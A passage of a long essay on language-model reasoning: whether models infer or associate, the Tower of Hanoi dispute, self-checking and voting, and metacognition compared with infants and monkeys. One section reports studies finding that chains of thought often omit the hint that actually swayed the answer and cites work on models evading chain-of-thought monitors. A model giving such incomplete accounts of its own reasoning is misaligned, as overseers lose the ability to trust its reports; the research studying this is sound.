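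Gottlieb and colleagues count both lasting beliefs and passing judgements as thoughts. The model could therefore judge that Baltimore is not in Texas while it processes the correction, and withdraw its claim for that reason, without any change to its weights. Neither they nor Chalmers draws this conclusion, but it is hard to avoid unless a passing judgement can never be someone's reason for acting. People often seem to act on passing judgements. A driver stops because the light is red, and may have forgotten it a minute later.

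Amnesia raises a similar problem, which Gottlieb and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose a woman can't form lasting memories but can still follow a short argument. She says that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, hears that it isn't in Texas, and takes back what she said. Ten minutes later she has forgotten the conversation and makes the same mistake. It would be strange to say that the correction can't have been her reason for taking the claim back, just because she later forgot it.

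Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that the model's old link between Texas and Baltimore is still there, just as the smell of lutefisk still causes nausea. If the user asks again in a new chat, the model may well say Baltimore. But the woman with amnesia will repeat her mistake too. Repeating the mistake shows that the correction didn't last, but not how it worked at the time.

Experiments also suggest that models form temporary representations of what a text says. Chalmers describes work by Belinda Li and colleagues, who gave a network sentences such as "The key is in the chest". They trained a small program, called a probe, to detect from the network's activity whether the key was in the chest. Feng and colleagues used several probes together to recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers warns that a probe may find a correlation that the network doesn't use, so the evidence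 is stronger when altering the activity also alters the behaviour. The Othello experiment met that standard, as did the one in which replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the number of legs in the model's answer. These results show that information can affect what a model does without being stored in its weights, though they don't prove that a model has beliefs.

### Whether the thinker is the model or the conversation

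In a footnote, Gottlieb and colleagues ask whether their question is about a model or one of the many instances of it that run at the same time, and say they hope the distinction doesn't matter. It does seem to matter for the frozen-weights argument, because an instance can change during a chat even though the model stays the same. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) makes this contrast when discussing which part of the system would have a mind, if any part did.

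*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) defines an instance as a model together with the text in its context, so "Baltimore is not in Texas" becomes part of the instance as soon as the user sends it. The paper's experiments compared instances that had written different reasoning before answering the same questions. Knowing what one instance said usually helped predict another, so instances of one model seem to share many beliefs. But predictions were generally better, sometimes by a large margin, when the evidence came from the same instance. If these are beliefs, then some of them depend on the conversation.

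Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who chat with a model are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of that conversation. He attributes only "quasi-beliefs" to it, meaning that it behaves as if it had beliefs. This is a very weak claim, since Chalmers says that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment has quasi-beliefs (quoted in Congdon, 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). So a model could have a quasi-belief about Baltimore without making any inferences.

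Congdon also objects that a single prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. A model told to act as a villain will immediately say the opposite of what it said before. He concludes that the model is predicting what fits the context, and that "belief" isn't a useful word for this. But an actor can also play a villain on request, and we don't conclude from this that the actor has no beliefs. The objection would be serious if a model treated an instruction to play a part the same way it treats evidence.

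### Whether the reason makes a difference

If a correction can be a model's reason for withdrawing a claim, we can test whether it is in a given case by changing the correction. If the user instead says "Baltimore is not in Ohio", a model that still withdraws its claim that Baltimore is in Texas is probably just reacting to being contradicted, since the new statement is true but has nothing to do with Texas. A model that follows the reason should also give up other claims that depend on Baltimore being in Texas, such as advice to visit it on a trip to Dallas.

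How the user words the correction may matter too. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Kümpel, 2026) argues that the way a belief is expressed has an important influence on how models respond to it. Larger models were less inclined than smaller ones to go along with claims in the context, and models trained to follow instructions were less inclined than base models. Some sensitivity to wording is reasonable, because a person who says "I'm certain" may know more than one who says "I think". But it is a problem if a confident tone persuades a model more than a relevant fact does.

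*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) measured how much new evidence it takes to move a model from what it has been told. Suppose someone tells a model that 70% of the balls in a machine are red, and the model then sees *m* new balls, *k* of them red. If what it was told is worth as much as *n* observed balls, its new estimate should be

$$\frac{0.70 \times n + k}{n + m}$$

With *n* = 54, seeing 10 new balls, only 2 of them red, should lower the estimate from 70% to about 62%. The larger *n* is, the less the new balls change the estimate.

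An ideal reasoner would use the same *n* however someone asked the question, but the models' *n* varied. With one way of asking, they gave what they had been told the weight of 54 observations. With another that should have had the same answer, no amount of evidence changed their answers. They also treated a list of 64 observations differently from a summary that contained the same evidence.

The models did much better when they first wrote down the counts. They then gave the 64 observations the weight of between 58 and 67, whether they had received a list or a summary. But if the written count was wrong, the answer followed it. So the models could use evidence from the context almost as an ideal reasoner would, but they failed to check whether they had copied it correctly.

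Two papers draw opposite conclusions from this kind of behaviour. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that a model moves from "smoke" to "fire" because the words often occur together. It cites tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted bad arguments unless explicitly asked for criticism. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that models regularly make reasonably good inferences about causes, logic, mathematics and other people, and that memorisation can't account for this.

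Gottlieb and colleagues would not accept a model's success as proof that it makes inferences. They point out that the human visual system has to work out what is in front of a person from incomplete information, but nobody thinks the person makes an inference every time they see something. This is a fair warning against drawing conclusions about a thinker from an ability alone. It is less persuasive when the same fact changes a model's answers to many different questions, because a separate association for each answer is then a less likely explanation.

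### Three accounts of inference

Whether the model made an inference also depends on what an inference is. Gottlieb and colleagues use three accounts of inference to show that bad inferences are still inferences. These accounts differ much more on the Baltimore exchange.

Paul Boghossian's account is the most demanding. He says that a thinker makes an inference only if they *take* one thought to support another. The model would have to take the fact that Baltimore isn't in Texas to support the conclusion that it isn't the capital. Boghossian doesn't think this requires having thoughts about one's own thoughts, but he does connect it with responsibility for bad reasoning. Writing "because Baltimore is not in Texas" doesn't show that the model met this condition, since Haiku also wrote that it had carried the one when it hadn't. The exchange therefore doesn't settle whether the model made an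 inference in Boghossian's sense, and it isn't clear what researchers would have to find inside a network to settle it.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require less awareness but a particular kind of mechanism. The thoughts must have parts arranged in a structure, as sentences do, and a built-in rule must lead from one to the other because of that structure. For the Baltimore exchange, the rule might be:

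- If *x* is the capital of *y*, then *x* is in *y*.
- *x* is not in *y*.
- Therefore *x* is not the capital of *y*.

The rule has to work for any *x* and *y*, including places the model has never seen together. Gottlieb and colleagues cite research suggesting that networks of this type don't connect variables to values in the way the rule needs. They also cite McCoy and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 applied a cipher's rule unreliably. But Feng and colleagues found that a network marks which name belongs with which country by giving the two a shared pattern of activity. That would be a useful part of a mechanism for applying the rule, but it isn't itself a rule. Even a model with structured thoughts might move between them by association, so researchers would need to show that the structure causes the move. On this account, the question is open, but experiments could answer it.

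Cameron Buckner denies that association and inference are sharply separate. He thinks the simplest inferences are judgements that one situation is similar to others, and that a thinker can learn to make them by association. His example is a group of lions that usually don't hunt giraffes, because a giraffe's kick is dangerous, but attack one stuck in a sandy riverbed, because they have learned that it can't kick them there. A model might be making an inference in the same sense if it recognises the user's correction as the kind that defeats a claim about a capital, and can also recognise when a correction is irrelevant.

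This would undermine the test that Gottlieb and colleagues use. They accept that the line between association and inference may be blurred, but say the blurring doesn't matter if every method of changing a model is a form of extinction or counterconditioning. They also imagine a lioness who attacks when the sand is slightly too thin to trap the giraffe, which kicks her in the head. They agree that, on Buckner's account, she made a bad inference. If the kick makes her more careful about thin sand, then counterconditioning has changed how she makes inferences.

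## The Tower of Hanoi dispute, and checking one's own work

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading reasoning models solved it with a few disks but failed completely with more. Critics replied that the test partly measured how much text the models could or would write. To solve the larger puzzles, a model has to follow one method for hundreds of steps without making a mistake, or find and correct any mistakes it makes.

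### Written steps as working memory

A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token, and a product such as 347 × 28 may need more than that. But the model can write out steps that are each small enough for one pass through the network, and read the earlier results when it produces later tokens, as a person does on paper. It can write "347 × 20 = 6,940" and "347 × 8 = 2,776", then add the two numbers to get 9,716.

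In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory of it every ten seconds. Each time, the reader can look at the board and add one word before forgetting again. The reader could still solve a long problem by writing down numbers and conclusions for later. They argue that a language model is in the same position, because whatever it uses from its earlier steps has to come from the text. Software usually stores the network's internal numbers from earlier passes to save time, but the model could recalculate them from the same text. Levy and colleagues cite mathematical work showing that writing intermediate tokens increases what a network can compute, at least for some specially constructed networks.

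Raju and Netrapalli (2026) suggest in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that writing down a result can also remove small errors. If the network's internal result is slightly off but "6,940" is still the best match, the model writes exactly 6,940 and the error disappears. If the error is larger, the model writes the wrong number, and later steps use it as if it were right.

### The puzzle

The disks all have different sizes and start on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to get the whole stack to peg C, moving one disk at a time from the top of one peg to another, and may never put a disk on a smaller one.

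The standard method is recursive, which means that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller versions of it. To move *n* disks from A to C:

1. Move the *n* − 1 smaller disks from A to B.
2. Move the largest disk from A to C.
3. Move the *n* − 1 smaller disks from B to C.

If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves for *n* disks, then

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \quad M(1) = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad M(n) = 2^n - 1$$

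Three disks take 7 moves. If disk 1 is the smallest, the moves are disk 1 to C, 2 to B, 1 to B, 3 to C, 1 to A, 2 to C and 1 to C. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take more than a million. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves but doesn't change the method, so the puzzle helps separate knowing a method from carrying it out.

### The Apple experiments

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models: two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on. It compared some of these with versions that answer without a long chain of thought. The models had to solve the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, which involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks, and getting people across a river. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal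 move made the whole answer wrong.

The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and none with nine disks.

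The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but began to write less near the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed. They were usually still well below their output limits. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how well the models can use extra thinking. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

They also gave the models the recursive method, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy hardly improved, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The same happened with the less well-known checkers puzzle. This is their strongest evidence against the view that the models reason reliably, because not knowing the method can't explain these failures.

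### The replies

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, according to Lawsen. His first objection is that some solutions were too long for the models' token limits. He estimates that a model needs about ten tokens for each move, so twelve disks take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000. The Apple experiments limited Claude and DeepSeek-R1 to 64,000. Some models also cut their answers short on purpose. The reason given in one output was "to avoid making this too long".

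The limit explains failures on the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed those with more than twelve disks. It doesn't explain a collapse at eight disks, which take only 255 moves. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, but thinks the models choose to stop early. Shojaee and colleagues answer this well by pointing to where the first wrong move typically came, which was within about the first hundred of 1,023 moves on ten-disk puzzles and around move 40 or 50 on eight-disk puzzles. Stopping early might leave a list of moves unfinished, but it wouldn't put a large disk on a small one.

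Lawsen's objection to the river puzzle is stronger. In it, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The researchers had included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible to solve, and counted the models' failures on them as failures of reasoning. They have since limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and point out that the models mostly failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

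Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning, and compare the program to software that does a student's integration exam. Each side is partly right. Writing the program shows that a model can state the method, perhaps from memory, since the program is in many textbooks. Listing the moves shows whether it can follow the method by itself. For most practical purposes the program is the better answer, as it would be for a person who needed 32,767 correct moves.

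Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the problem of length, they asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks, and often moved disks back and forth legally without getting closer to a solution. These results come from one model and ten attempts per size, and a model that starts partway through a puzzle has to work out which part of the plan it has reached. Even so, the results make it unlikely that length was the whole problem.

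The length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. The same model solved river puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These take about 200 crossings, but they can be solved by having two pairs cross and one pair bring the boat back, and repeating this until everyone is over. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work.

### How small errors add up

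Suppose a model follows the right method but makes a mistake on one move in a hundred, at random, and never notices. Its chance of solving the whole puzzle is then 0.99 multiplied by itself once for every move:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success if 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
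| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Each added disk doubles the number of moves, so the chance of success falls steeply even though the model does the same thing at every step. A sudden collapse in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has no method. The doubling also means that halving the error rate lets the model handle only about one more disk.

In the most recent rerun, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave nine kinds of puzzle to six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They again report high accuracy on small puzzles and an abrupt drop on larger ones, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They assume that a system following a method would get worse gradually, so they take the abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching. But the formula behind the table above, which they also give,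 predicts an abrupt drop for a system that follows the method with occasional slips. Models released since then may cope with more disks, but without some way of catching errors they would probably still reach a limit eventually.

Raju and Netrapalli argue that small errors explain the collapse. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They numbered the disks in random order, so that the models couldn't recite a memorised solution, and supplied a simple rule that determines which disk to move next. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew.

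The table's assumption of separate random errors did not fit their data well. They think that the errors within one answer are related, because the network repeatedly pays slightly too much attention to irrelevant parts of the text. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: *r*, the amount of noise, and *q*, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

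With *r* = 0.0001, for example, accuracy would be 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. The full formula fitted most of their results on eight tasks, including arithmetic and reversing lists. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made the model follow one method, the formula fitted again.

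Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the collapse isn't a failure of reasoning. Their results support the view that the models can follow a rule with some noise. But a formula that fits the accuracy can't show everything that happened inside the model, and Shojaee and colleagues complained partly about the models' inconsistent methods. In one of their examples, Claude got through more than 100 moves of a ten-disk puzzle but failed before move 50 with twelve disks. If the error rate per move were constant, the first mistake should come around the same move, on average, in both puzzles.

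Noise also explains only why a mistake happens, not why it stays in the answer. The rule against putting a disk on a smaller one is easy to check, and a model that checked it reliably would catch every illegal move.

### People without paper

Shojaee and colleagues did not test people, so readers can easily compare the models with an ideal person who never loses their place. Someone with real disks can do very well with a simple trick. They move the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and in between they make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. They only need to remember the direction and whether the smallest disk moves next. Ten disks would take about half an hour at one move every two seconds.

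Without disks or paper, the same person would have to remember where every disk is while reciting the moves. Most people would probably lose track long before move 1,023, even if they could explain the method perfectly, but that wouldn't show that they can't reason.

A model's situation is somewhere between these two. It has a written list of its moves but no picture of the pegs. Unless it has also written down the positions, it has to work out from the list which disks are on peg B after 200 moves. A careful person would write down the positions or ask to use the disks.

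### Doubting without checking

People who do the puzzle on paper can also look back and find a mistake. Models can write as though they were checking their work without checking anything. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes an attempt at seven disks by Qwen3-4B, a small model, without a long chain of thought. At move 23 it put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It then made more invalid moves and wrote at move 63 that all the disks were on peg C, although seven disks need at least 127 moves.

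*Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes a stranger case, a puzzle with 18 disks in which the number of times each disk moves has to match the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, and so on, where each number is the sum of the two before it). The model correctly recalled that the minimum for *n* disks is 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1. It then wrote that the required total was more than this minimum, wrote "Wait", as people do when they notice a problem, and repeated almost the same sentence without adding up the numbers. The first 18 Fibonacci numbers add up to 6,764 and the minimum for 18 disks is 262,143, so doing the sum would have shown that the puzzle is impossible.

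Asking a model to review its own answers does not reliably correct its mistakes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to review and improve their own answers. On school-level maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after a second. Earlier studies had found improvements, but some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This gave the model the most useful part of a check, which is finding out whether an answer is wrong.

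These models are now old, and nobody had trained them to review their work in this way. The result shows that the ability to produce an answer doesn't guarantee the ability to judge it. The same is true of many people who answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle.

### Training a model to check

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model could learn to recheck its work without worked examples of how to do so. DeepSeek gave a base model maths and programming problems whose answers a program could test, and rewarded it for correct answers and for using the required format. During training, the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, began to write longer answers and more often went back over earlier steps or tried a different approach. Its accuracy on a difficult American school competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek-R1, the model that Shojaee and colleagues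 tested, came from the same project and had some additional training.

Rechecking presumably became more common because it appeared more often in attempts that ended correctly, which is decent evidence that at least some of it was useful. It doesn't show that training created the ability from nothing, since the texts used for pre-training include people rechecking their work. Shojaee and colleagues found that, on an older set of maths problems, ordinary models found a correct answer about as often as reasoning models if they could make several attempts with the same total number of tokens. Reasoning models did better on newer competition problems, perhaps because those problems need more reasoning or because fewer of them had leaked into the training data.

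Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces from the puzzles also show the limits of this habit. On medium puzzles it often wrote wrong solutions first and a correct one later, so looking again helped. On easy ones it often found the right solution early but then explored wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles it often settled on an early wrong solution and never found a right one.

Another weakness of rewarding the final answer is that a model gets the full reward even if it reaches the right number by bad reasoning. A proof may also have no final number to compare, because the steps are the answer. DeepSeek addressed these problems in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, from November 2025, by training a model to judge proofs. This verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. During training, it was rewarded for matching the scores of human experts.

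But the verifier could give a bad proof the right low score while citing problems that weren't in it. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the problems the verifier cited were real. After DeepSeek added this check to the verifier's reward, DeepSeek's measure of the quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

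DeepSeek then used the verifier to train a model that writes a proof and then assesses it. Part of the model's reward depends on whether the assessment is accurate, so it gets more reward for identifying a flaw in a bad proof than for rating the proof perfect. Before this training, the model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find mistakes. DeepSeek reports that the finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard competition for university students, when it used a lot of computation to write and check many proofs.

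Finding a real gap in a proof and repairing it is much closer to checking than writing "Wait" is. Someone who doubts that a next-token predictor can check its work has to explain what is missing when a model does this. They could answer that the verifier is also a language model and may miss the same gap, whereas proof software applies fixed rules.

### When a second look helps

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and then checks each answer by solving the question again in the same way. If it makes the same mistakes, it will approve all 100 answers, including the 20 wrong ones, so the check adds confidence without improving accuracy.

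Now suppose that a different checker is also wrong 20% of the time, but its errors have nothing to do with the model's. It approves 64 of the 80 right answers and only 4 of the 20 wrong ones. Of the 68 answers it approves, 94% are right:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} \approx 0.94$$

The checker is no better at the task than the model. It helps because it makes different mistakes.

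The same checker can do harm if the model is already very good. Given 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones, it would reject 19 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. A model that changed every rejected answer would spoil 19 and fix at most 4. Something like this may have happened to GPT-4 in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, since it started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

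A good check therefore uses a different method from the original answer. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, adding up the two prices exposes the mistake, while subtracting again would probably repeat it. This is also a reason for a model to start again without its earlier attempt in the context, because a wrong step there can mislead the check.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies the idea to a Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes more than a million moves. Its system gives each move to a separate run of a model, repeats the run until one answer leads the vote by a large enough margin, and discards responses that show signs of trouble. It completed the task without a mistake.

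Voting can greatly reduce mistakes when the errors in different runs are unrelated. If each run gets one move in a thousand wrong, a majority of three is wrong about three times in a million, and a majority of five about once in a hundred million. Over a million moves, a majority of three would make about three mistakes on average, and a majority of five almost none. But voting can't correct a move that the model always gets wrong, because every run makes the same mistake.

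The system's success shows that next-token predictors can carry out a very long procedure when other software divides up the work and compares the answers. People also rely on such arrangements, for example when a second accountant checks the books. The success doesn't refute Shojaee and colleagues, who tested single models on the whole puzzle.

### Whether the written steps are the reasoning

It is tempting to read a chain of thought as a transcript of how the model reached its answer. Levy and colleagues think this confuses intermediate results with the calculation that produced them. They use the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get 42, you multiply pairs of the earlier numbers and add the products:

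$$1 \times 14 + 1 \times 5 + 2 \times 2 + 5 \times 1 + 14 \times 1 = 42$$

Someone who writes only "1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42" has written down everything needed for the next step, but a reader can't tell from the list that the writer multiplied anything. The writer could also add 10 to every number, giving "11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52", and subtract it again before each calculation. Anyone who knew the code could use this list just as well.

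Levy and colleagues point to experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning text still gave accurate answers. But their code for the Catalan numbers is hypothetical, and they accept that pre-training on ordinary language may encourage models to use words with their usual meanings. Showing that a chain of thought could be in code provides little evidence that a particular one is.

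There is better evidence that chains of thought leave things out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the answer in the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, the hint appeared in only 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. The rest contained other reasons, much like the explanations of the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings.

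However, a model can follow a hint without writing any steps, so the hint may not appear in the text. A ten-disk puzzle or a long multiplication is different, because the model probably needs its written results to continue. Emmons and colleagues make this distinction in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). The written steps can be part of the work or an explanation made up to suit an answer. Researchers can test which by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. In the experiments with red balls, for example, a wrong written count led to a wrong estimate, so the count was part of the work.

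Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, objects to calling any of this reasoning. He argues that if reasoning means thinking logically and systematically, repeated next-token prediction does not guarantee it. Two texts that mean the same thing should lead to the same continuation, but training on likely text makes this only approximately true. He prefers to call the process "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from data.

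Repeating simple operations doesn't rule out reasoning, since a computer following a perfectly logical program does the same. Højer is right that training doesn't guarantee consistency. But people also change their answers when someone rewords a question, and we usually say they reason imperfectly, not that they don't reason.

His standard does suggest a fair test, which is to rename the disks. The puzzle stays the same, so a model that follows the method should do equally well. If its accuracy drops with unfamiliar names, at least part of its success came from remembering how solutions usually look.

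## An unfamiliar name, and noticing that one does not know

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday by thinking harder, the way they might correct a wrong sum by redoing it. Without looking it up, the best they can do is notice that they don't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

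Some critics think models are bound to fail in this way. Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that a model can't monitor its uncertainty and must always produce some output. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*, also say that models lack any metacognitive regulation, with nothing comparable to people's doubts and hesitations, though they accept that these often fail, especially under time pressure. Their paper proposes a framework but doesn't test this claim, and they admit that the evidence is weaker for models than for people.

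### Infants who ask for help

People can notice their own ignorance before they can talk about it. Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don’t know*, tested 80 infants aged 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, and after a delay of 3 to 12 seconds the infant pointed to the box they wanted to open. On some trials a curtain blocked the infant's view while the experimenter hid the toy, so the infant could only guess. Half the infants had learned beforehand that they could ask their parent for help instead of pointing, while the other half had to choose alone.

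Infants who could ask for help chose the right box 66% of the time when they pointed instead of asking. Those who couldn't ask were right 56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Both groups pointed to the right box on about the same share of all trials, but the group that could ask pointed to the wrong one less often. If these infants had done better only because they enjoyed the game more with a parent involved, they should also have given more right answers. They asked more often when they hadn't seen where the toy went, and also after longer delays.

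The group that could ask also did better on the trials where they had seen the toy (69% against 57%), which is evidence that the infants had not only learned to avoid trials with the curtain. Goupil and colleagues also doubt that the infants learned by association which trials usually went badly, because each infant had at most two trials at each level of difficulty and the infants didn't ask more often as the experiment went on.

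Infants might instead turn to a parent by default when no answer comes to mind. Goupil and colleagues reject this because infants in the other group sometimes turned to their parents too, and did so no more often on difficult trials. Only 15 infants did this, so the comparison is less convincing than the rest of the experiment.

The ability also varied a lot. Of the 40 infants who could ask for help, 14 never did, and those 14 were right no more often than the infants who could not ask.

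In a later experiment, reported in *I don't know but I know who to ask*, Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise found that even 12-month-olds turned to the better source of information, and only when they needed it. *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems* describes a study of 64 American children, who began turning up their palms to show ignorance at around age two and saying things like "I don't know" between 22 and 26 months.

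### Monkeys, and the feeling of knowing

Goupil and colleagues adapted their experiment from one that Robert Hampton published in 2001. In his, a rhesus monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test. Picking out the same picture from several earned a peanut, and a mistake earned nothing. Declining the test earned a less attractive food pellet. On some trials the monkey had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, so they seem to have declined more often when they had forgotten. They chose before they saw the test pictures, so they can't have been reacting to how hard those looked.

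Gliga and Southgate (2016) write in *Metacognition* that apes, dolphins and even rats also have some abilities of this kind. Researchers still disagree about whether trained animals monitor their own memory or have learned which situations rarely bring a reward.

Adults can describe what they are monitoring. In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't recall an answer, they said whether they felt they would recognise it, and then tried to pick it from a list. They succeeded more often on questions where they had this "feeling of knowing". So a person can have some information about whether a fact is in their memory even when they can't recall it.

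### Confident and wrong

People often fail to notice that they don't know something, and how well they do can depend on how they are tested. In *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016) varied how much 3- and 4-year-olds knew about the contents of a box. The children judged their ignorance fairly well when deciding whether to tell someone else what was inside. But when the researchers asked them outright whether they knew, they tended to overestimate their knowledge.

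Researchers often test adults by asking how confident they are in their answers. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If someone says they are 70% sure of each of ten answers and gets seven right, their confidence matches their accuracy. If they get only five right, they look overconfident. Ten questions are too few to be sure, though, because someone whose answers each have a 70% chance of being right will get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time. Researchers therefore use many more questions.

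In experiments by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein in the 1970s, people who said they were certain of an answer were right only about 80% of the time. Overconfidence is usually worst on hard questions, and people can be underconfident on easy ones.

A person can be well calibrated without noticing which facts they are missing. Someone who gives 70% confidence for every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. Psychologists call the ability to make this distinction metacognitive sensitivity.

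People also overrate how well they understand things. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how each device worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because trying to explain the devices had shown them what they didn't know. The drop was smaller for facts such as the capitals of countries, perhaps because people find out at once whether they can name a capital.

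### A default of not answering

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles unfamiliar names as part of their examination of its internal features. It answered basketball when they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when they asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, it answered that it couldn't tell.

The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group, so the model can answer. An unfamiliar name leaves the default in place. To test this, the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features during the question about Michael Batkin, and Haiku said he played chess.

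The same mechanism may explain some hallucinations. The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model couldn't recall which papers were his.

People make a similar mistake. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise unusual arithmetic problems and decide very quickly each time whether they could remember the answer or would have to calculate it. When numbers they had practised came back with a different operation, people often still thought they could remember the answer, even though they had never seen that problem.

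Haiku's mechanism resembles an explanation that Goupil and colleagues rejected for infants, that they ask for help when nothing else comes to mind. One could reasonably deny that such a simple mechanism is metacognition. However, Haiku is hard to reconcile with Rosenbacke and colleagues' claim that nothing inside a model signals that it has gone from remembering to guessing. They also write that models contain potentially useful signals but no component that interprets them. In Haiku, other parts of the network use one of these signals, and changing it changes whether the model answers. The mechanism's weakness is that a familiar name is poor evidence of knowing a particular fact about the person.

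### Calibration before and after post-training

Pre-training gives a model a reason to be well calibrated. Suppose it sees many two-choice questions on which its preferred answer is right 70% of the time. If it gives that answer a probability of *q*, its average loss is

$$-0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log(1-q)$$

With *q* = 0.9 the loss is about 0.76, and with *q* = 0.7 it is about 0.61, the lowest possible. Training to reduce the loss therefore pushes an overconfident model towards 70%. Kalai and colleagues prove a more general version of this for whole texts.

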